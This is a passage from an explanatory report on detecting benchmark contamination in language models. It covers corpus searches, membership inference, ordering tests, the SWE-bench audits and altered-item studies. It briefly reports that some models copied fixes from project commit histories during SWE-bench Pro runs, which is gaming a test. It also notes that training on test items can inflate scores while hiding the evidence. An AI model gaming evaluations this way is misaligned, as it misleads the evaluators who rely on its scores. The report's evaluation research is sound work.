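These rates might be higher on unfiltered data, because Olmo 3's developers had already run their own filter, which probably removed many of the easiest matches.

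Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labeled by hand. It missed at most 4% of the exact and reworded duplicates, but when the training problem was a harder one that contained the test problem, it missed 30% of pairs for Codeforces and 17% for MBPP. It also labeled up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

The researchers treat their totals as lower bounds because the judge misses some duplicates and they searched only a sample of the pretraining data. But false matches add up when each test item has 100 or more candidates. If the judge wrongly accepted 5.5% of pairs at random, an item with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would get at least one false match more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.945^100). The errors were not random, however, and in one repeated check the judge never accepted a completely unrelated pair. The researchers also had a stronger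 model, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck the accepted pairs, so the 76% figure depends heavily on how well that recheck worked.

Duplicates of this kind can raise scores even on test items that have no duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on reworded versions of half the items in a murder-mystery reasoning test, at roughly the rate they had estimated for real training data. Accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than for models fine-tuned on clean data. Comparing clean and flagged items would miss this part of the gain. Some of the gain may be real skill, though. In a separate experiment, training on reworded MBPP exercises raised the score on a different coding test from 55% to 67%.

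### Searching open corpora

Outsiders can run these searches themselves when the training data is public. Razeghi, Mekala and colleagues (2022) built an early tool, Snoopy, for searching the Pile, an open 800-gigabyte corpus. It shows how often a term appears in the Pile alongside the test scores of models trained on it. Newer tools, such as the one in *Infini-gram mini*, can look up exact passages in much larger collections.

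These tools can settle whether an exact passage was in a model's training data only if the model was trained on a corpus they cover. For a closed model, a match is still a warning, because if a test item appears in an open web crawl, other developers' crawlers could have collected it too. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because a closed model's training data may include newer, licensed or machine-written text.

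Evaluators of hacking skill should also search the training data for the answers, separately from the exercise text. The answer, or flag, is usually a single "word" of well under 50 characters, so neither the 13-word rule nor the 50-character rule would detect a write-up that contains the flag but doesn't quote the exercise.

### Removing the overlap and retraining

The most direct way to find out whether overlap raised a score is to remove the overlap from the training data and retrain the model. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) did this with small models in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, which studies whether a model scores higher when its training data uses words in similar proportions to the test. From DCLM, an open web corpus, they selected the 20% of documents that best matched the word frequencies of seven common tests. They trained one 1.34-billion-parameter model on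 these documents and another on a random selection, using 70 billion tokens for each. The first model averaged 62.4% on the seven tests and the second 58.3%, a difference of 4.13 points.

The lead might have arisen because the selection favored documents containing the test questions, so the researchers checked in two ways. First, they kept the same models and dropped every test item that shared a 13-word run with the corpus. This removed 161 of 36,934 items, and the lead became 4.16 points. Second, they deleted every document in the corpus that shared a 13-word run with any of 12 tests, which was 0.13% of 630 million documents. They then repeated the selection on the remaining documents and trained new models from scratch, and the lead was 3.40 points.

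Retraining addresses two weaknesses of the first check. Dropping test items doesn't undo what the model learned from the overlapping documents, which may still help it with the remaining questions. Dropping items also changes the test, possibly making it harder or easier. With retraining, the old and new models answer the same questions, so a difference in difficulty between flagged and clean items cannot distort the result.

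The drop from 4.13 to 3.40 points is within the normal variation between training runs, so it is not good evidence that overlap helped. Kim and colleagues go too far in concluding that they have ruled out contamination as the explanation for the lead, because a 13-word search leaves paraphrases and translations in the data. Their evidence is also a single comparison between small models, on a corpus that had very little overlap before any was removed. Even so, the choice of documents raised scores by more than 3 points after they removed all the overlap their search found. A developer could truthfully report almost no overlap for a model even if training data that resembled the test had raised its score considerably.

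### What a search can miss

The result of a search depends on its settings. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes two small models whose developers adapted Meta's method to check their scores. For the larger model, overlap had a statistically significant effect on DROP when they searched for runs of 13 tokens, but not when they searched for runs of 20. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the well-known analyses of GPT-3's training data and of the web corpus C4 are not directly comparable because they used different run lengths and normalization. An overlap figure means little unless the developer also gives the run length, normalization and threshold.

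Long matches can also occur when the test question itself was not in the training data. When Zhang and colleagues searched the Pile, they found matches on news quotations, stock exam phrases and the alphabet. The search in *IronLLM* (2026) reduces this problem by giving more weight to rare words and by checking whether both the questions and the answers match.

A word search misses almost all of the overlap when the training data contains test questions in translation. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, then tested them on the English originals. All four models scored higher the more translated questions they had seen. With the full set, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 69.0% for one model and from 55.3% to 58.1% for another. The effect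 was inconsistent on a reading test that supplies the relevant passage.

Synthetic data causes a similar problem when a model rewords a copied test question into a paraphrase that no word search will find. Spiesberger and colleagues say their estimates are probably too low for closed models because the Olmo 3 pretraining data contains relatively little reworded text. A developer that has kept the documents and prompts it used to generate the synthetic data can search those too, since they may still contain the original wording.

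A search can also miss overlap because it leaves out part of the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of its 450 logic questions shared a 13-word run with one source in the training data. The original check covered the other sources but skipped this one because the team assumed it was only for testing. Removing the overlapping questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model.

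Leaving post-training data out of a search is especially risky, since a few copies at that stage can have a large effect. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3. The model's score on the puzzles rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and they think direct training on the test is the likely cause. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error, which outsiders could find only because the data was public.

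## What can an evaluator find out without seeing the data?

When the training data is secret, an external evaluator can usually only prompt the model and see its answers, and sometimes the probabilities the model assigned to them. The evaluator can look for signs in the output that the model was trained on a test, or use tests that are less likely to have leaked into the training data.

### Asking the model to recite the test

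The simplest check requires only prompting the model and reading its replies. The evaluator gives the model the start of a test item, asks for the rest, and compares the reply with the original. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, that passage was almost certainly in its training data.

For multiple-choice tests, Abbas and colleagues used a probe called TS-Guessing, which hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to fill it in. A capable model can often work out the right answer, but it is unlikely to reproduce the exact wording of a wrong one unless it has seen the question. They also shuffled the options first and checked whether the model still named a position from the published version.

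The probe detected little in their experiment with Arabic translations, even though the exposure had raised all four models' scores. One model named the old position 65% of the time at one level of exposure, compared with 25% expected by chance. Another stayed close to chance throughout, and none of the four recovered much of the hidden wording. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar weakness when it gave models 40% of each question and asked for the rest. This method worked if the models had trained on the original wording but mostly failed if they had trained on a paraphrase. A model may therefore have seen a test even if it cannot recite it.

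The probe can also suggest that a model has seen data it hasn't, because models guess well. Much of the evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 software-repair tasks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models correctly named file paths up to 76% of the time for code in their training data and up to 53% of the time for outside code. Models can evidently name many unseen files from knowing how software projects are usually laid out, so only the difference between the two rates is evidence of memory.

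*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) distinguishes degrees of leakage. Human experts revealed each SWE-bench Verified problem to a model piece by piece, from broad to specific, and recorded what it could recall. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the problems, and on more than 18% it recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests that grade it. The 18% figure is safer to rely on, because a good programmer might guess the affected file or the general repair from the problem description.

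### Likelihood scores

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for the training text, so a test item with an unusually high probability may be one the model has seen. Inferring exposure this way is called membership inference, and it requires the log-probability of each token in a text that the evaluator supplies. *Cross-Context Verification* notes that this requirement prevents evaluators from using the method on most models available only through an online service.

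The simplest score is the average log-probability of the whole text, but predictable writing scores high whether or not the model has seen it. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, for example the lowest 20%. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few improbable words, and training on the text makes them more probable. Suppose the two least likely tokens in a ten-token sentence have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02. The Min-K% score, using natural logarithms, is −4.26. If training raised the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.20, the score would be −1.96. An evaluator sees only one of these scores and has to judge whether it is high for that kind of sentence.

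Researchers usually report how well such methods work as an AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods on open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except code from GitHub, where it reached about 0.7.

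Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why it is hard to detect whether a model was trained on a particular text. Models usually train on each text only about once, in a corpus so large that one passage has little effect. Unseen text is also rarely completely new: on average, the unseen Wikipedia passages shared 32.5% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. Earlier studies reported better results, but their unseen texts were often newer than the seen ones, so a method could succeed only by telling old writing from new. An evaluator who compares an old public test with newly written questions could likewise mistake a difference in age for evidence that the model was trained on the old test.

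A later experiment avoided the problem with dates. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. For documents that the model saw only once, during this stage, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.527. The best score computed from the model alone had an AUC of 0.566.

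A reference model, trained without the documents in question, helps by giving a baseline for how probable a text would be anyway. Banaei and colleagues had a nearly ideal one from the original training run, which used the same data in the same order without the inserted documents. With this reference, the AUC rose to 0.767. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the method detected only 3.8% of the seen ones. If one document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms. Repetition made detection much easier, and the method detected 79% of papers that the model had seen eight times, although that figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

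Pooling documents also helps, and suits an evaluator who wants to know about a whole test rather than one question. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, but with an earlier published version of the model as the reference, it took 87. The comparison documents have to be of the same kind as the ones being tested. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen research papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the papers wrongly looked like training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

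A test writer could prepare for such a check by publishing a random half of the new questions and keeping the rest private. An outsider would still lack a closely matched reference model for a closed model. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that stronger methods, which train reference models, can beat random guessing at identifying what a pretrained language model was trained on. These methods often require too much computation to run at that scale.

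### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a check for contamination that limits the rate of false alarms. It needs log-probabilities but no reference model. The questions in many test files are in an arbitrary order, which a model may memorize if it trains on the file. Without that training, the model should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other.

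The evaluator joins the questions into one long text in their published order and records its log-probability. The evaluator then shuffles the questions m times, records the log-probability of each version, and computes:

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the published order) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is as likely as the published order, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If the model had never seen the file, the published order would be the most likely of the 100 versions only once in 100 such tests. If four shuffles were at least as likely as the published order, p would be 0.05.

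This version cannot give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so strong evidence requires many passes over the whole test. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version that cuts the file into consecutive blocks and shuffles the questions within each block. For each block, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. A standard statistical test then checks whether the average difference is above zero.

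To test how much exposure the method could detect, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, each repeated a known number of times. The block version detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed the three that appeared once. In further trials, the method became reliable at about four copies. That many copies raised scores substantially in some of Bordt and colleagues' experiments.

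Oren and colleagues also checked four existing open models against eight public tests and found little evidence of exposure. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, which is borderline given that they made about 30 comparisons. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports more evidence of exposure for multilingual tests. At a p-value threshold of 0.001, the ordering test flagged every open model in the study except the base version of Google's Gemma. It did flag the instruction-tuned version, which suggests that the exposure may have happened in post-training.

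A low p-value is convincing only if the published order is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU don't meet this condition. Numbered items or duplicates, for example, can make one order more likely for reasons unrelated to training. Oren and colleagues recommend that test writers shuffle their questions before publication and say that they did.

The method also detects training on the test questions only if the model saw them in their published order. It would suit a public file of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology better than a set of hacking challenges, because write-ups of the challenges are usually on separate web pages, and a model could memorize them all without learning any order.

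### When later training hides the evidence

Later training can weaken these traces without removing the gain in score. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on half the questions from six tests, with worked answers. Several likelihood methods, including Min-K%, could then partly separate seen questions from unseen ones, with an average AUC of about 0.73. After a fairly short run of reinforcement learning on other problems, these methods performed close to chance.

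The exposed model kept much of its score advantage after reinforcement learning. Before that training, it led a clean model by almost 9 points on average across the six tests. After both models had reinforcement learning on clean problems, the exposed model averaged 45.6 and the clean one 40.5. Further supervised fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the exposure in the way reinforcement learning did, so simple forgetting probably does not explain the effect.

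Detection was even harder when the researchers took models that were already good at reasoning and trained them on test questions as the last step. One 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 48.4 to 60.1, but nearly all the detection methods performed about as well as guessing. The exposed models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen, which removed the difference the methods rely on. A developer could therefore deliberately inflate a score and leave little evidence for an outsider to find.

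A model can also see test questions during reinforcement learning, which rewards its successful answers instead of directly raising the probability of the training text. Tao, Wang and colleagues found that existing detection methods were close to random guessing for questions seen only at this stage (*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, 2025).

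Tao and colleagues propose a method called Self-Critique. The evaluator asks the model to solve a problem, shows it its own solution, and asks for a different one. The method then compares how the model's uncertainty changes from token to token in the two answers. Similar patterns suggest that the model cannot leave a line of reasoning that training rewarded. Tao and colleagues report AUC improvements of up to 30% over other methods. But Self-Critique needs token probabilities, and a problem with only one natural solution might look memorized when it isn't.

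Post-training doesn't always erase the evidence. Banaei and colleagues put their model and a reference model through the developer's full post-training recipe, including reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average effect remained. But they were looking for traces of mid-training documents, and they had a reference model that no outsider would have. Without one, a negative result is only weak evidence that the data was absent. Angulo and colleagues conclude that probing a closed model cannot verify the absence of overlap, and that a truthful report must often list overlap as "unknown".

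### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create and used to track how well its models could do software engineering on their own. Each task gives the model a description of a problem in an open-source Python project and the project's code from before the fix. The model must change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to exposure in training and faulty grading.

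The first signs of exposure came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them involved Django, a framework for building websites. The hidden tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

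OpenAI then checked more widely with an automated version of the recitation probe. For each task, GPT-5 prompted three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, its description, the original human fix and the hidden tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit details, and could vary its questions, the background instructions and the opening words of the other model's reply.

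After each turn, a judge model labeled how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions. Staff then manually reviewed the strong cases that appear in the published account.

All three models recited details of specific tasks. From a fragment of one task description, GPT-5.2 produced the key condition that the fix adds, which stops a login attempt early if the username or password is missing. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for another task and quoted a comment and four lines of code. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description, the exact change to a rule for valid usernames, and the line numbers.

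These examples are good evidence that every model tested had some exposure, but they differ in strength. Claude quoted lines that the fix deleted, so those lines were already in the code a model receives at the start of the task. Quoting them shows close memory of the project but is weaker evidence that Claude had seen the fix. The other two fixes became part of Django, so a model could have learned them from later versions of Django even if its developer had removed every copy of the test from its training data.

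The audit does not show how many points any model gained from exposure. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks with strong evidence or compare accuracy on seen and unseen tasks, so an evaluator cannot use the earlier formula to correct the scores. The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of the test, so exposure would account for about 6 points of its score if that was the only reason it solved them. Some of those solutions may have been lucky guesses, though, and exposure may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

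*BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated the ten best results on the public leaderboard after excluding the cases its tool flagged as contaminated. Success rates fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms. On tasks rated as one to four hours of work, all ten results fell by more than 20%. The researchers infer that models rely more on memory as tasks get harder. These figures depend on how accurate the tool is, and a model might have solved some of the excluded tasks without any exposure.

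Developers can run such a screen themselves, but an outside evaluator then has to trust it. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic said in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had checked three SWE-bench test sets for signs of memorization and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores.

The second part of the audit concerned faulty grading. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details such as a particular function name and so rejected working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

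These flawed tests lower scores, but exposure raises them. A model that has seen the original fix may know the unstated detail that the tests require, so passing such a task is a warning sign of exposure, like answering one of the broken hacking exercises that Transluce found.

Outside evaluators could run the same probe on a closed model, since it requires little more than ordinary access. But they would have to send the solutions to the company that runs the questioning model, and hints to the developer of the model under test. For a private test of hacking or biology, this could cause the leak that the evaluator wants to rule out.

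### The trouble with the replacement

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's probe had also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but the cases were much rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

The best models' success rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of those tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as possibly faulty. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set). Human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

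This second audit examined the quality of the tasks, not whether models had seen them in training. Some of the faults make the benchmark too hard, as in SWE-bench Verified, and others make it too easy because weak tests let an incomplete fix pass. Because of these faults, an evaluator who found no contamination would still not know what the score meant.

Models had also found answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. An evaluator can prevent this without knowing anything about the training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the older test, explains that the research group blocks network access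 and deletes all project history from after the original problem report. Epoch AI now labels that test as flawed.

### Canary strings, held-out tests and new tests

Test writers can also try to prevent exposure by putting a canary string in every file of a test. A canary string is a unique marker, usually a long run of random characters. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Outsiders can use the string to check for exposure, because a model that completes it from its first few characters has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it.

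OpenAI advises developers to filter strictly for canary strings and advises test writers to password-protect their files. A canary string protects a test only if the developer searches for it, and only in copies that include it. A contestant's write-up of a hacking challenge normally won't include it, nor will a paraphrase written by another model. If a model fails to produce the string, the developer may have filtered the data, or the model may have seen the string too rarely to memorize it. The evaluator has to take the developer's word that it ran the filter, including on post-training data.

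Al-Lawati and colleagues describe an arrangement for held-out tests in which a trusted third party holds the questions and runs the evaluation. This arrangement makes the results harder for others to check. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the evaluator still has to trust the developer's promise not to keep the prompts or train on them, and its statements about whether the training data covered the public sources the questions are based on.

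A test written after the knowledge cutoff cannot have been in the training data if the cutoff date is right. The evaluator usually gets that date from the developer, and the date may not account for newer material added in post-training. The evaluator can check it by asking the model about events after the cutoff, but a model that fails these questions may still have trained on a few recent documents.

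A test can also be only partly new. *SWE Atlas* uses task descriptions and grading criteria newly written by experts, but the original solutions were already in public code. The paper therefore compares the models' solutions with the originals on two measures of similarity. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.10 and 0.16, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.08 and 0.14, far below what copying from memory would produce. The paper acknowledges that these low scores do not rule out contamination. A model could remember how the original fix worked and write its own version.

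New tests also expire, because a test that is too recent to be in one model's training data may be in the next model's. Replacing tests regularly takes a lot of work, and Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that it makes scores hard to compare over time. This is a particular problem for dangerous-capability tests, because an evaluator may need to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one.

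Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but developers cannot easily train on. When a model reads a question, it produces intermediate numbers that it uses to write the answer. A test writer would publish some of these numbers instead of the question's text, and evaluators would convert them for use with other models. The proposal is still theoretical and depends on accurate conversion between very different models. Evaluators would also need to feed the numbers directly into the model, which for a closed model would require the developer's permission.

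## How can recall be told apart from general skill?

A model cannot have memorized the answers to a new, private test, but it may have been trained on thousands of similar problems. Its skill may then cover only problems of that type. To predict how the model would do on other problems, an evaluator needs to know whether the score came from narrow or general skill.

### From recall to general skill

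Recall means reproducing all or most of an answer from training. A model with narrow skill can solve new problems of a familiar type with a method it has practiced. A model with general skill can also solve problems that require it to adapt a method or combine several. These are points on a range, and a model can be at different points on it for different items in the same test.

Take the earlier question about a baker who sells 12 loaves every morning and 7 every afternoon, and how three imaginary models might answer it:

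| Question | Recall only | Narrow skill | General skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: loaves sold in five days | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Same, with 8 loaves every afternoon | 95 (wrong) | 100 | 100 |
| Original sales, reversed: days needed to sell 380 loaves | 95 (wrong) | Often wrong | 20 |

How much narrow skill matters depends on what the test is supposed to show. Angulo and colleagues, who call the problem of familiar templates "distributional" contamination, set no fixed threshold for it. They want evaluators to decide before scoring which changes to the items leave the tested skill the same, then report scores on both the original and the changed items, with margins of error. A gap between the two scores is evidence of this problem only if it is larger than chance would explain, and even then it isn't proof.

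### Altered-item tests

An evaluator can change the names, numbers or structure of a test item. New names leave the answer the same, so a lower score suggests the model relied on the wording. New numbers usually change the answer, so a model that repeats the old answer gets the item wrong. Structural changes include reversing the question, adding a condition, and chaining two problems so that the answer to the first is a number in the second. A model that solves 90% of each kind of problem separately should solve about 81% of the chained pairs (0.9 × 0.9). A much lower rate suggests it has trouble combining the steps.

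Suppose a model gets 80% of the original items right and 70% of the variants. Some or all of that gap could be luck. To find out, the evaluator divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance:

z = (p_original − p_variant) / √[p_original(1 − p_original)/n + p_variant(1 − p_variant)/n]

Here n is the number of items in each set. With 100 items in each, the standard error is √(0.0016 + 0.0021), or about 0.061, and z is about 1.6, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. If the model were equally good at both sets, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. With 500 items in each set, z is about 3.7, and such a gap would appear by chance less than once in 4,000 times. The 95% margin of error also shrinks, from ±12 points to ±5. Small private tests are therefore poorly suited to this method. With 21 items in each set, the number in OpenAI's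 test on unpublished laboratory results, z would be only about 0.75.

The formula treats the two sets as unrelated. If each variant comes from one of the originals, the evaluator can learn more from the same data by counting the pairs on which the model's result changed. If b is the number of pairs in which the model got only the original right, and c the number in which it got only the variant right, then z = (b − c)/√(b + c). With 100 pairs, the same 10-point gap gives z = 2.7 if b is 12 and c is 2, but only 1.6 if b is 25 and c is 15. In the second case, the model's result often changed in both directions, so the gap is weaker evidence that it memorized the originals.

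A high z-score makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the variants may be harder. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes how researchers rebuilt two standard image-recognition tests by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model scored substantially lower on the new images, but the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. If adaptation to the old test had caused the drop, the newer models' scores should have fallen the most, because those models had had more time to adapt. A drop shared by all models is more likely to come from a difference between the tests.

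### GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic

The best-known altered-item studies concern GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a matching set, GSM1k, without help from AI models. Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,375 passed review, and the researchers kept the 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

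Three checks compared the difficulty of GSM8K and the new problem set. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones. Two language models that predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral families showed this gap, while the leading models of the time showed little or none. Even the models that scored lower were not relying on memory alone. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

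Leaked items explained only part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was modest (0.36). A mathematics model that assigned the text a fairly low probability had one of the largest drops. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the right chains of reasoning in training without seeing the problems themselves. Other developers may have collected training data that resembled the test, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

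In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Accuracy fell by between 0.3 percentage points, for GPT-4o, and 9.2, for an early version of Mistral-7B. The effect also depended on the type of change. Google's Gemma2-9B got 87% of the 100 originals right, 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both.

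GSM-Symbolic also tested models on math word problems with an added clause that sounded relevant but should not affect the answer. One problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points, and by 32 for GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

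*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* disputes how much can be concluded from changing the names and numbers in test problems. In one published template, the original problem had a total of 62 toys, but the template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Larger numbers lead to more arithmetic slips, even when a model sets up the problem correctly. The paper used results from simple addition problems to estimate how often two models would get all of this template's arithmetic right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points across the test. For Llama3-8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover one template out of 100, so they show only that unequal difficulty could explain the drop for some models.

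### Later results

A fuller reanalysis supports part of that criticism. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reran 20 models on GSM-Symbolic with a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Eight of them showed a statistically significant drop in accuracy from the original problems to the variants. Larger numbers in the variants partly or fully explained several of these drops, and only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

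*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the irrelevant-clause test with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. The original questions were never released, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. The models' scores again dropped sharply. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117. In a typical rejected clause, three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, a detail that a careful reader might well use. On the 117 approved questions, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

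This is good evidence that ambiguous questions caused most of the large drops on the new questions, and they may have caused many of the original drops too. It is weaker evidence that no effect remains, because the score of a model with a true accuracy of 95% would vary by about 4 points either way on 117 questions. The filter may also have kept the clauses that are easiest to recognize as irrelevant. GPT-5.5 approved 12% of the clauses, while a second AI reviewer approved 36%, although the drops were also indistinguishable from zero on that larger set.

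Rewording can still lower scores on knowledge questions. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, to describe key people, places or ideas indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Scores for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each fell by 14.6 points, while GPT-4o's score did not fall.

Several features of this study weaken the case that the models had memorized the originals. An indirect description adds a step of reasoning, so the new questions may be harder. GPT-4o scored almost 9 points higher on a simpler set of paraphrases that it had also written, while the average score fell. This suggests that the choice of writer affected the results. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. That is implausibly low for such a strong model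 and points to a fault in the prompting or scoring.

An evaluator who can't write equally hard variants can compare how much successive models improve on old items and on new ones. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming inside a game engine, has 46 tasks from October 2025 and 38 from April 2026. For each model, the researchers subtracted the April score from the October score, then checked whether this gap was larger for newer models than for older ones from the same family. If the October tasks are 10 points easier for both models, that difference cancels out when the gaps are compared.

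The gap showed no detectable change, but the margin of error was wide. The October tasks had been public longer, but only the April tasks had published solutions. If newer models had trained on those solutions, they would have improved on the April tasks, which could hide any improvement on the October tasks from longer exposure.

### Training on the test task

Scores can rise without any test item leaking if models are trained on the kind of task the test uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It includes adding question-and-answer data to pretraining and choosing a pretraining mix by its benchmark results, as the K2 Team did with its 13 standard tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare.

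They tested 56 base models, which had been through pretraining but not fine-tuning, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, and C is the amount of computation used in pretraining. c is the point where models start to do better than random guessing, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises with computation. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. That advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

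The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on plenty of similar data.

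Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers trained only some of the older models on the practice data, those models gained an advantage of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' advantage. Training all the models on the data removed this advantage.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. On ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the evaluator checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. When the same questions listed the options and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Their lead on MMLU also almost disappeared when the options weren't listed. Memorizing the questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem mainly to have been better at answering in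 the multiple-choice format.

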